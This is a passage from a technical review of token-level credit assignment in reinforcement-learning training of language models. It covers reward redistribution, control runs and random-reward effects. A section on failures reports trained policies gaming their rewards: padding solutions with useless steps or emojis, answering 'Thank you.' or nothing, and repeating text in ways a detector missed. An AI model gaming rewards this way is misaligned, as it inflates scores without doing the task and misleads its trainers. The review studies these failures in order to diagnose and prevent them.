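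Chan and colleagues also use a mixture that gives the attention rewards a weight of $\beta$ and the full score a weight of $1-\beta$. They acknowledge that the guarantee they claim does not hold at $\beta=1$, where only the attention rewards remain. When they used ABC to train a model to write positive film reviews, average reward rose with $\beta$ and seemed to peak at 1, even though the guarantee does not apply there.

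Koo and colleagues extend the claim to all additive attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME. Their proof has the same gap, because their potential adds up the attributions of the tokens so far, but they compute those attributions on the whole text. The proof also covers the raw attributions, but in training they convert these into positive shares that add up to 1 and multiply each share by the score.

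In one experiment, an automatic search for the best mixture of SHAP, LIME, attention and the full score gave the full score zero weight. The policy's average test reward was still 4.44, compared with 4.35 for ordinary PPO. Training therefore won't necessarily fail without the guarantee, since the bias may be small or even helpful.

Incremental scoring does meet the condition. For RED, Li and colleagues use the reward model's score for the text so far as the potential, and this score is a function of the state. Even intermediate scores close to chance, like those Nikulkov found, would therefore only add noise. Each RED reward depends only on the prefix and the new token, although Li and colleagues describe the rewards as depending on the complete sequence.

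Li and colleagues also tested how much error RED can tolerate. They added random noise to the token rewards, adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same, and still got better results than ordinary PPO. But noise unrelated to the policy's choices cancels out on average, so this test couldn't have revealed a bias.

In the same paper, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO. On a question-answering dataset, the average reward for a LLaMA model was −0.43 with ABC, 1.46 with ordinary PPO and 3.48 with RED. Li and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't reflect how much each token actually contributes to the reward model's score. Bias from later text is another possible cause, and the experiment can't separate the two. However, ABC did better than ordinary PPO on all three tasks in the paper that introduced it.

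### Discounting, value functions and the full score

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ tokens later by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so the timing of a reward matters even if the prefix condition holds. Suppose d's reward of 0.6 arrives immediately and c's reward of 1.0 arrives a hundred tokens later. With $\gamma=0.99$, c's reward is discounted to about 0.37, so training favours d.

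For incremental scoring, write $v_s$ for the reward model's score after token $s$. The discounted sum for token $t$ is

$$\gamma^{T-t}v_T+(1-\gamma)\sum_{s=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{s-t}v_s-v_{t-1}.$$

Only the last term is a baseline. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 tokens remaining, the final score gets 37% of the weight and the intermediate scores get 63%, so errors in the intermediate scores can now change what the policy learns. Chan et al. and Koo et al. trained without discounting.

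PPO usually also reduces noise by replacing part of the later rewards with its value function's predictions, which is called bootstrapping. A parameter $\lambda$ controls the mixture, and a reward $k$ tokens later has a direct weight of $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda=1$ there is no bootstrapping, and the value function is just another baseline. At $\lambda=0.95$, a common setting, a reward 100 tokens later has a direct weight of 0.6%, and the rest of its effect has to come through the predictions.

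Suppose a method gives d a reward of 5 immediately and subtracts 4.4 a hundred tokens later, while c gets its 1.0 immediately. The prefix condition holds, and both totals, 0.6 for d and 1.0 for c, are right. A value function that has learned to predict the −4.4 will correct for it, but if it still predicts zero everywhere, d gets a credit of about 4.97 and training favours d over c until the predictions improve.

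A perfect value function can't correct a reward split that depends on later text. In the original example, it would predict expected rewards of 0.30 after c and 0.54 after d.

Chan et al. and Koo et al. both found that dense rewards greatly reduced the value function's loss. Chan et al. suggest that a more accurate value function makes the gradient less biased. But some of the reduction is automatic, because once a split has given out half the score, only half is left to predict, and the same relative error produces a quarter of the squared loss.

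Mixing in the full score reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With a weight of $\beta$ on the split, the last token's reward in the example is $1-0.70\beta$ for c and $0.6-0.06\beta$ for d, so c gets the higher reward only if $\beta$ is below 0.625. Before tuning the mixture, Koo and colleagues gave the token-level scores a weight of 0.8, which would give d a reward of 0.55 and c only 0.44. Mixing makes no difference on average for splits that meet the prefix condition.

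### When extra rewards went wrong

Several papers describe policies that learned to exploit dense rewards. In most of these cases, the trainer added step rewards to the outcome score, so the policy could raise its total reward by changing the number or kind of steps it wrote.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9% to 30.6%. When a PRM's score for every step was added to the reward, accuracy was only 11.2% after the first epoch and later fell further. The model had learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5.

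Their remedy, Delta, gives step $k$ the reward $q_k-q_{k+1}$, where $q_k$ is the PRM's score for that step. The sum from step $k$ onward is then $q_k$ plus the reward for a right answer, so adding steps no longer increases it. Each reward depends on the *next* step, which violates the prefix condition, but the method works because of this violation. The process rewards of a whole solution add up to just $q_1$, so an unbiased gradient of that total would leave out the PRM's scores for all later steps, whereas Delta uses each step's own score. Accuracy was 30.7%, or 31.4% when they also capped the scores, a small gain over answer checks alone.

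Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also found that adding up PRM scores ruined training. Their 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25, because steps that discussed the problem scored better than attempts to solve it. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Their method, PURE, makes the value of a solution depend on its worst step. It weights each step's PRM score $q_i$ by

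$$\frac{e^{-q_i/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{-q_j/0.1}}.$$

These weights depend on the whole solution, so PURE also violates the prefix condition. Suppose the first step scores 0.4 and the second could score 0.3 or 0.8. The weighted totals, 0.33 and 0.41, rank the two solutions correctly. But the second step's own reward is 0.22 if it scores 0.3 and only 0.01 if it scores 0.8, so training would favour the weaker step. The model evidently still improved despite this bias, as PURE reached an average accuracy of 49.3% without answer checks, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone.

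PURE's other failures had different causes. One variant subtracted the group's average step reward from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to put its whole answer into a single step. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the model eventually gave answers such as "Thank you." or nothing at all, because the PRM scored these empty steps highly.

The collapse at step 365 came from a separate run, which combined answer checks with doubled process rewards. At step 361, some responses that the answer checker accepted had become very long and repetitive. Reward and accuracy fell sharply within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward for a right answer from such responses, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed.

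*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports both longer and shorter solutions. One of its reward formulas gave a 40% weight to the fraction of steps that the PRM marked as correct. The model raised this fraction by splitting simple operations into many correct steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training later took 39.

Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to write a single step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division, but division alone gives every fully correct solution a total reward of 1, regardless of length. The formula also subtracts the average step reward from each step, as in the PURE variant. If that average is 0.05, a fully correct solution gets 0.95 with one step and 0.5 with ten, before scaling.

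Their Selective Advantage method is closer to redistribution because it adds no reward. It starts with one advantage for the whole solution and sets it to zero for steps that the PRM rates correct in failed solutions or wrong in successful ones. It had the best accuracy of the formulas they tried (44.0%, compared with 41.1% for giving every token the same advantage). But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the PRM missed errors in long solutions, so most steps kept their advantage. The formula could also explain the growth, because a useless but correct step gains credit when the solution succeeds and loses none when it fails, so its average credit is positive.

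### A teacher that favoured repetition

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. The token's advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

In one pairing, the student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In another, 99.4% of the trained student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although the teacher's responses were almost never too long and never severely repetitive. The student's accuracy still rose, from 0.2% to 5.4%.

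Cui and colleagues found warning signs in the student's responses from before training, which they ranked by average advantage. Correct and shorter responses ranked highest in the successful pairing, but overlong, repetitive ones ranked highest in the other, where the student could solve almost none of the competition problems. A likely reason is that both models can predict repeated text almost perfectly, so its advantage is close to zero, which is higher than the negative advantages of most other tokens. Leaving responses that hit the length limit out of training raised average accuracy by 3.08 points.

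Each advantage here meets the prefix condition because it depends only on the text up to its token, but there was no outcome score for the token rewards to add up to. The condition can prevent harm from dividing a good total score badly among tokens, but it can't fix a reward that scores bad responses higher than good ones.

### How far the lesson carries over

A split that preserves each response's total reward can't produce the failure Gao and colleagues saw, because extra steps don't add to the total. The policy can still learn to write more if the split depends on later text, as the example with equal shares shows. No published experiment appears to have measured the size of this effect for ABC or Shapley values.

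Many of the other failures came from rewarding bad responses. An answer checker that accepts endless repetition, or a PRM that rewards "Thank you.", would mislead a policy under uniform credit too. Chan and colleagues warn that a method that optimizes the reward model more effectively could worsen overfitting to it. They saw no sign of this with ABC but did not explore the question fully.

Any processing between the token rewards and the gradient must also preserve the total. Subtracting an average from every step makes the total depend on the number of steps, and setting some advantages to zero removes penalties. Adding token rewards to a GRPO advantage, as Wu and colleagues do, supplements the outcome signal instead of dividing it up. A trainer should therefore check the numbers that multiply the gradients, and track response length and the number of steps from the start of training.

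## Testing whether a training gain comes from better credit

Papers on token rewards mostly judge a method by the benchmark scores of the policies it trains. A higher score shows that something about the training run helped, but better credit is only one of several differences between that run and one with uniform credit. Additional training runs can separate the effects of these differences, but most papers include only one or two of these runs.

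### Other reasons a score can rise

- Rescaled updates. Adding a bonus to the advantage makes updates larger, and larger for some responses than for others, much like changing the learning rate from one response to the next.
- Lower variance. Reducing the weight of tokens that don't affect the outcome makes updates less noisy, even if the method is wrong about which of the other tokens matter.
- Changed exploration. Giving uncertain tokens more or less weight changes how quickly the policy settles on one way of answering.
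- Information from a second model. A PRM or a fact checker knows things that a check of the final answer doesn't reveal.
- Contamination. If the policy saw the benchmark problems in pretraining, training may just make it better at recalling the answers. A baseline trained on the same data benefits too, but not necessarily to the same extent.

The runs below use the same prompts and the same number of updates, and differ only in the token weights.

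| Run | Token weights | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | The same for every token | Whether the method gains anything at all |
| Independent random weights | A new random number for each token | Whether training tolerates noisy weights |
| Shuffled weights | The method's own weights, in random order within each response | Whether it matters which tokens get the heavy weights |
| Inverted weights | The method's own weights with their ranking reversed | Whether the opposite credit does harm |
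| Verified error spans | Penalties only on passages known to be wrong | How much correct error localization could add |

If the method uses a second model, the uniform run should use that model's score too, and give it equally to all tokens.

### Why random weights should match uniform credit

Suppose each token's weight $w_t$ is a random number with mean $\mu$, independent of the response and its advantage $A$. Then

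$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The average update has the same direction as with uniform credit and differs only in length. Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels a constant factor like $\mu$. The argument still holds with the clipping in PPO and GRPO, because a positive weight multiplies both terms that the clipped objective compares.

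Random weights add noise. If the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, the variance relative to the signal grows by a factor of $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/\mu^2$. For weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this factor is $\tfrac13/\tfrac14=\tfrac43$, which has about the same effect as making the training batches a quarter smaller.

Training can tolerate much more noise than that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that supply rewards. If a checker randomly accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and randomly rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, the average learning signal shrinks to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ of its normal size. In one of the studies, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions should have left a fifth of the signal. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9%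 without flips.

Comparing random weights with uniform credit is therefore only a sanity check. The two runs should match even if perfect credit would double the gain, so a match doesn't show that credit is irrelevant. A large gap would suggest an effect of step size, a bug or luck.

### What shuffling and inverting add

Random weights usually have a different spread from the method's own weights. Shuffling the method's weights within each response keeps their values the same and changes only which tokens get them. If the gain came from rescaling some responses, the shuffled run would still show the gain.

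When the weights average 1 in each response, shuffling them leaves the average update the same as with uniform credit. But shuffling adds noise, especially when the weights are concentrated on a few tokens. With an effective-token ratio of 0.33, the variance roughly triples. A shuffled run can therefore do worse than uniform credit because of noise alone, so a method has to beat both. The method that Zhai and colleagues tested on database queries beat both.

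Beating the shuffled run doesn't prove that the credit is correct. A method that merely favours uncertain tokens, numbers or late tokens could also beat it by changing exploration. Shuffling only among tokens with similar surprisal and position would rule out most of these explanations.

Inverting the token weights tests whether a training gain comes from concentrating updates on a few tokens, regardless of which ones. If it does, the gain should remain after the inversion. Khandoga and colleagues got worse results with inverted weights than with uniform credit, which suggests that the choice of tokens mattered.

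### OAR, a study that measured both credit and gain

In January 2026, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared several kinds of token weights on two measures: how well they pick out decisive tokens, and how well the resulting policies solve problems. Their own method, OAR, gives more weight to tokens that influence the final answer. The more accurate version, OAR-P, replaces one token at a time with padding and measures how far the policy's prediction of the answer moves:

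$$I_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P^{(t)}\big),$$

where $P$ is the original distribution over the answer and $P^{(t)}$ is the distribution without token $t$. A cheaper version, OAR-G, estimates the influence from gradients. Both versions shrink the weights of tokens below a threshold, increase those above it, and rescale the weights to average 1.

The influence score doesn't use the reward, so in a wrong solution the heaviest penalty goes to the tokens that most influenced the wrong answer, which may not be the tokens that contain the mistake.

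| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Independent random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

For the two larger models, these averages include three scores that count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. On single-attempt scores alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.8 with uniform credit and 51.9 with OAR-P. Random weights came within half a point of uniform credit on all three models, as expected from the argument. These weights were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the paper mentions no rescaling, so they did not match OAR's weights in total or concentration.

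To test how well each method assigned credit, Li and colleagues took 500 correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. For each token, they substituted the policy's second choice, completed the solution by always picking the most likely token, and called the original token causal if the new answer was wrong. They then checked how many of the causal tokens each method ranked near the top. OAR-P had the highest recall, followed by OAR-G, with entropy well behind. The benchmark averages followed the same order.

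A cleaner comparison varied only how OAR measures the change in the predicted answer. Of the three definitions tested, those with higher recall also had higher accuracy. But the differences in accuracy were tiny. The best two definitions scored 78.4% and 78.0% on MATH-500, which is two problems out of 500. The rankings on recall and accuracy would also match by chance one time in six.

The recall test has several other weaknesses:

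- It used only correct solutions, so it can't show whether penalties fall on errors.
- It used only one continuation per token, which makes each label noisy.
- The policy's second choice may be a token it almost never writes, in which case the original token has almost no advantage, even if replacing it ruins the answer.
- The test resembles OAR-P's own procedure, which also replaces one token and looks at the answer.

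Besides choosing different tokens from OAR, the entropy run adds a bonus to the advantage, which increases the reward for uncertain tokens in good responses and reduces their penalty in bad ones. The bonus doesn't preserve the total advantage, so part of the gap between the two runs may come from rescaled updates.

Results from other settings of OAR-G show that a good token ranking isn't enough to improve accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy was 75.8% with uniform credit, 78.1% with a low threshold, 74.2% with a high threshold, and 70.1% with a version that only shrank weights. The three OAR-G versions turn influence scores into weights differently but rank the tokens the same way, so a recall test on the same responses would give them all the same result.

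A version that only increased weights became unstable and scored 61.3%. By the paper's formula, its weights differ by at most a factor of three within a response, which makes it one of the mildest settings. Such mild weights seem unlikely to have lowered the score by 14 points, so something else in the training run may have caused the drop.

OAR's controls didn't include shuffled or inverted weights. The most informative addition would be a run with OAR-P's weights shuffled among the tokens, because it would show how much of the 2.4-point gain depends on which tokens get which weights.

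### When random rewards raise scores

Unlike random token weights, random rewards for whole responses should teach the model nothing, because the average update is zero when the advantage is independent of the response. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore appeared without correct credit for responses or tokens. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's release.

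Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.8 can gain 0.16, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random updates might therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies, such as working through problems in code.

Contamination could also explain a training gain. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

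Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They derive bounds showing that the bias from clipping is too small to be a meaningful learning signal, although clipping makes the policy more deterministic. They also find gains in Llama and QwQ models, which the contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. In their view, stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong responses that could get a reward by chance.

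Mao, Yu and colleagues tested that idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026). They took two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. Averaged over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6 with one set of responses. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points. Both checkpoints were trained on the same lucky wrong answers, so these can't explain the difference. The problems were synthetic, so contamination can't be the whole explanation either.

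The instruction in the prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random updates can bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't fully use.

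These experiments also show how misleading a single run can be. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Ordinary training varies less, but token-credit gains are often only 2 or 3 points. If repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% probability takes about

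$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2^2}{2^2}\approx 16$$

runs per method.

Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family of models, adding a random-reward baseline, and using benchmarks newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. All three models in the OAR table are also Qwen models. On AIME 2025, OAR-P raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 9.4% to 12.2%. Its gain therefore isn't limited to problems older than the model, but the increase is less than one problem in 30.

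### Separating the split from the second model

Part of the gain from P2T, Wu and colleagues' gradient method, could come from the knowledge in its process reward model (PRM). P2T gained 5.8 points over using answer checks alone. The PRM's step scores account for 2.6 of those points, and splitting the scores among the tokens accounts for the other 3.2.

The gain from splitting is surprisingly large for such a small change in the rewards. If $R_s$ is the step's score and $w_t$ is token $t$'s share of the influence within the step, the token's reward is

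$$r_t=R_s+\eta\,w_t\,R_s,\qquad \sum_{t\in s}w_t=1,$$

with $\eta=0.5$. In a 50-token step, the first term adds up to $50R_s$ and the second to only $0.5R_s$, or 1% as much. Accuracy also barely depended on $\eta$. It stayed between 53.2% and 53.8% as $\eta$ went from 0.25 to 1, compared with 50.6% at zero. If better placement produced the gain, doubling or halving the amount of credit that the method moves should probably have made more difference. Shuffling the weights within each step would test this directly.

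P2T may also be a case where less accurate credit trained better. A signed version gives more reward to tokens that raised the step's score and less to those that lowered it, which is closer to what the attribution measures. Its accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 53.8% for the version that uses only the size of the influence. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms don't balance within a step. If so, the total reward would explain the lower accuracy, not the signs.

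However, the published versions of the paper describe this comparison differently. In the conference version, Wu and colleagues report the same two accuracies for a plain gradient and for integrated gradients. That version also sets the weights with a softmax of the signed scores. In a bad step, this formula gives the heaviest penalty to the token that *raised* the score most. The accuracies on individual benchmarks are the same in both versions, so it's unclear which formula produced them.

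### Credit per action and credit per token

Finer credit isn't always better. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, August 2026) compares credit per token with credit per action for agents that do household tasks, search for answers and shop online. A stronger model reads successful attempts at a task and writes guidance. The policy then scores its own past actions with and without the guidance, and actions that the guidance makes more likely get more credit or less blame. The weights that make this adjustment stay between 0.6 and 1.4 and average 1 over each attempt.

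| Environment | Uniform credit | Per token | Per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 74.2% | 79.7 ± 2.9% | 86.3 ± 1.4% |
| Search-QA | 36.4% | 42.9 ± 1.7% | 43.4 ± 1.2% |
| WebShop | 63.3% | 72.1 ± 3.9% | 78.1 ± 2.6% |

The figures are averages over three runs. Credit per action did clearly better than credit per token in two environments, while the Search-QA difference is well within the variation between runs. The environment responds to a whole command, so differences in credit between the tokens of one command may be mostly noise, which averaging removes. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' result for ALFWorld, where equal shares within each command worked as well as their method's shares. But credit per token beat uniform credit in all three environments.

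The quality of the guidance also mattered. Success in ALFWorld was 76.9% with generic advice and 79.2% with a randomly chosen successful attempt. Since the guidance affects only how the weights divide a fixed total, this is some evidence that the placement of credit mattered. But the credit comes from changes in the policy's own probabilities, not from a reward model's score. The paper is also an unfinished draft that leaves some settings blank and describes the sources of its main results as pending final verification.

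### Training with credit on known errors

The verified-span run in the table of controls measures how much error localization could help if it were nearly perfect. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of this test. The researchers used xCOMET, a model that marks translation errors as minor, major or critical. They turned each severity into a reward for the words in the error span and compared these token rewards with a single score per sentence. The token rewards produced better translations, according to both automatic measures and human judges, and made training steadier.

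But xCOMET's marks are predictions, not verified errors. The marks also contain more information than a sentence score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the rewards are placed. The size of the rewards also mattered. The standard severity weights worked less well than a set that Ramos and colleagues designed.

BALTO, from June 2026, comes closer to a clean test. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a response to its financial questions were hallucinated. BALTO gives each hallucinated token an advantage of −1. If a response has $N^-$ hallucinated tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, each supported token gets $N^-/N^+$, and every other token gets zero. With 6 hallucinated tokens and 120 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.05, and the advantages sum to zero.

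All the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison used the same language model as a fact checker, so BALTO didn't have a better-informed checker than the others. People reviewed the checker's work on 90 responses. In the claims it correctly identified as false, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were actually wrong, and it marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens. But only 81.3% of the claims it labeled unsupported really were.

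The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on the financial questions. Informativeness measures whether an answer keeps enough of the information in the original model's answer. The combined score is informativeness multiplied by the share of responses without unsupported claims.

| Credit | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, based on the share of correct claims | 51.1 | 46.9 |
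| BALTO | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| BALTO, penalizing whole false claims | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| BALTO, missing 20% of wrong tokens | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| BALTO, penalizing 20% of supported tokens | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| BALTO, no reward for supported tokens | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| BALTO, half the reward for supported tokens | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| BALTO, twice the reward for supported tokens | 54.1 | 48.8 |

Correct placement clearly helped, and corrupting it by 20% in either direction removed much or all of the gain. But the last three rows show that correct placement isn't enough. Without a reward for supported tokens, the penalties fell on the same kinds of error, yet the combined score was far below that of uniform credit. Only 78.2% of responses were free of unsupported claims, compared with 91.7% for uniform credit. Just halving the reward also left the combined score well below that of uniform credit. The balance between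 reward and penalty therefore mattered as much as finding the errors.

BALTO also differs from uniform credit in that it ignores error-free responses instead of rewarding them, and its gradients were roughly a tenth as large on another dataset. For a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, a separate judge preferred the uniform-credit answers to BALTO's in 57.7% of comparisons on the financial questions, although Li and colleagues report a higher combined score for BALTO there too. Placing the same number of penalties on random factual tokens, with the same balance, would isolate what the checker's marks contribute.

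### Useful credit and correct credit

Several of these papers rely on the fact that a training signal can be useful without being a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions can be noisy, so they keep the full step score on every token to limit the damage. Yang and colleagues accept that a higher probability under the guidance "need not indicate task progress", so they restrict the weights. Li and colleagues describe OAR's influence score as an imperfect stand-in for the effect on the reward.

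This reply should be taken seriously for two reasons. Under the prefix condition, misplaced credit cancels out on average. Correct credit can also have little effect, because the gradient on a token's own logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) is proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives that token. If the policy gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99, penalizing that token barely changes the policy. A method that misses the predictable later tokens of an error span therefore loses little.

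But the reply supports only the claim that a method helps training, and some papers claim more. The conference version of P2T, for example, describes the method as "surgical credit assignment" that finds the flawed tokens responsible for a failure. A benchmark gain can't support that claim, and neither version of the paper compares the token scores with marked errors.

A graded experiment could test how far usefulness depends on correctness:

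1. Collect failed responses with verified error spans, and put heavy penalties on those spans.
2. Move 25%, 50% or all of the heavy penalties to correct tokens with similar surprisal and position, keeping the total and the spread the same.
3. Train several policies at each level and plot the gain against the share of the penalty on real errors.
4. Measure the same share for the method under test, give its weights the same total and spread, and add its gain to the plot.

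If the curve is flat, placement doesn't matter in that setting. If the curve rises and the method lies close to it, error localization probably explains the gain. If the method lies well above the curve, something else must be contributing, such as exploration or credit for good choices that error marks don't capture, and the reply would be right about that method. BALTO's corrupted runs are a partial test, but they also changed the balance between reward and penalty.

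A check that takes less compute is to train briefly with each set of weights and count how often the policy repeats the marked kinds of error on new prompts. Correct credit should reduce those errors faster than other kinds, but there is no particular reason to expect this from a larger step size.
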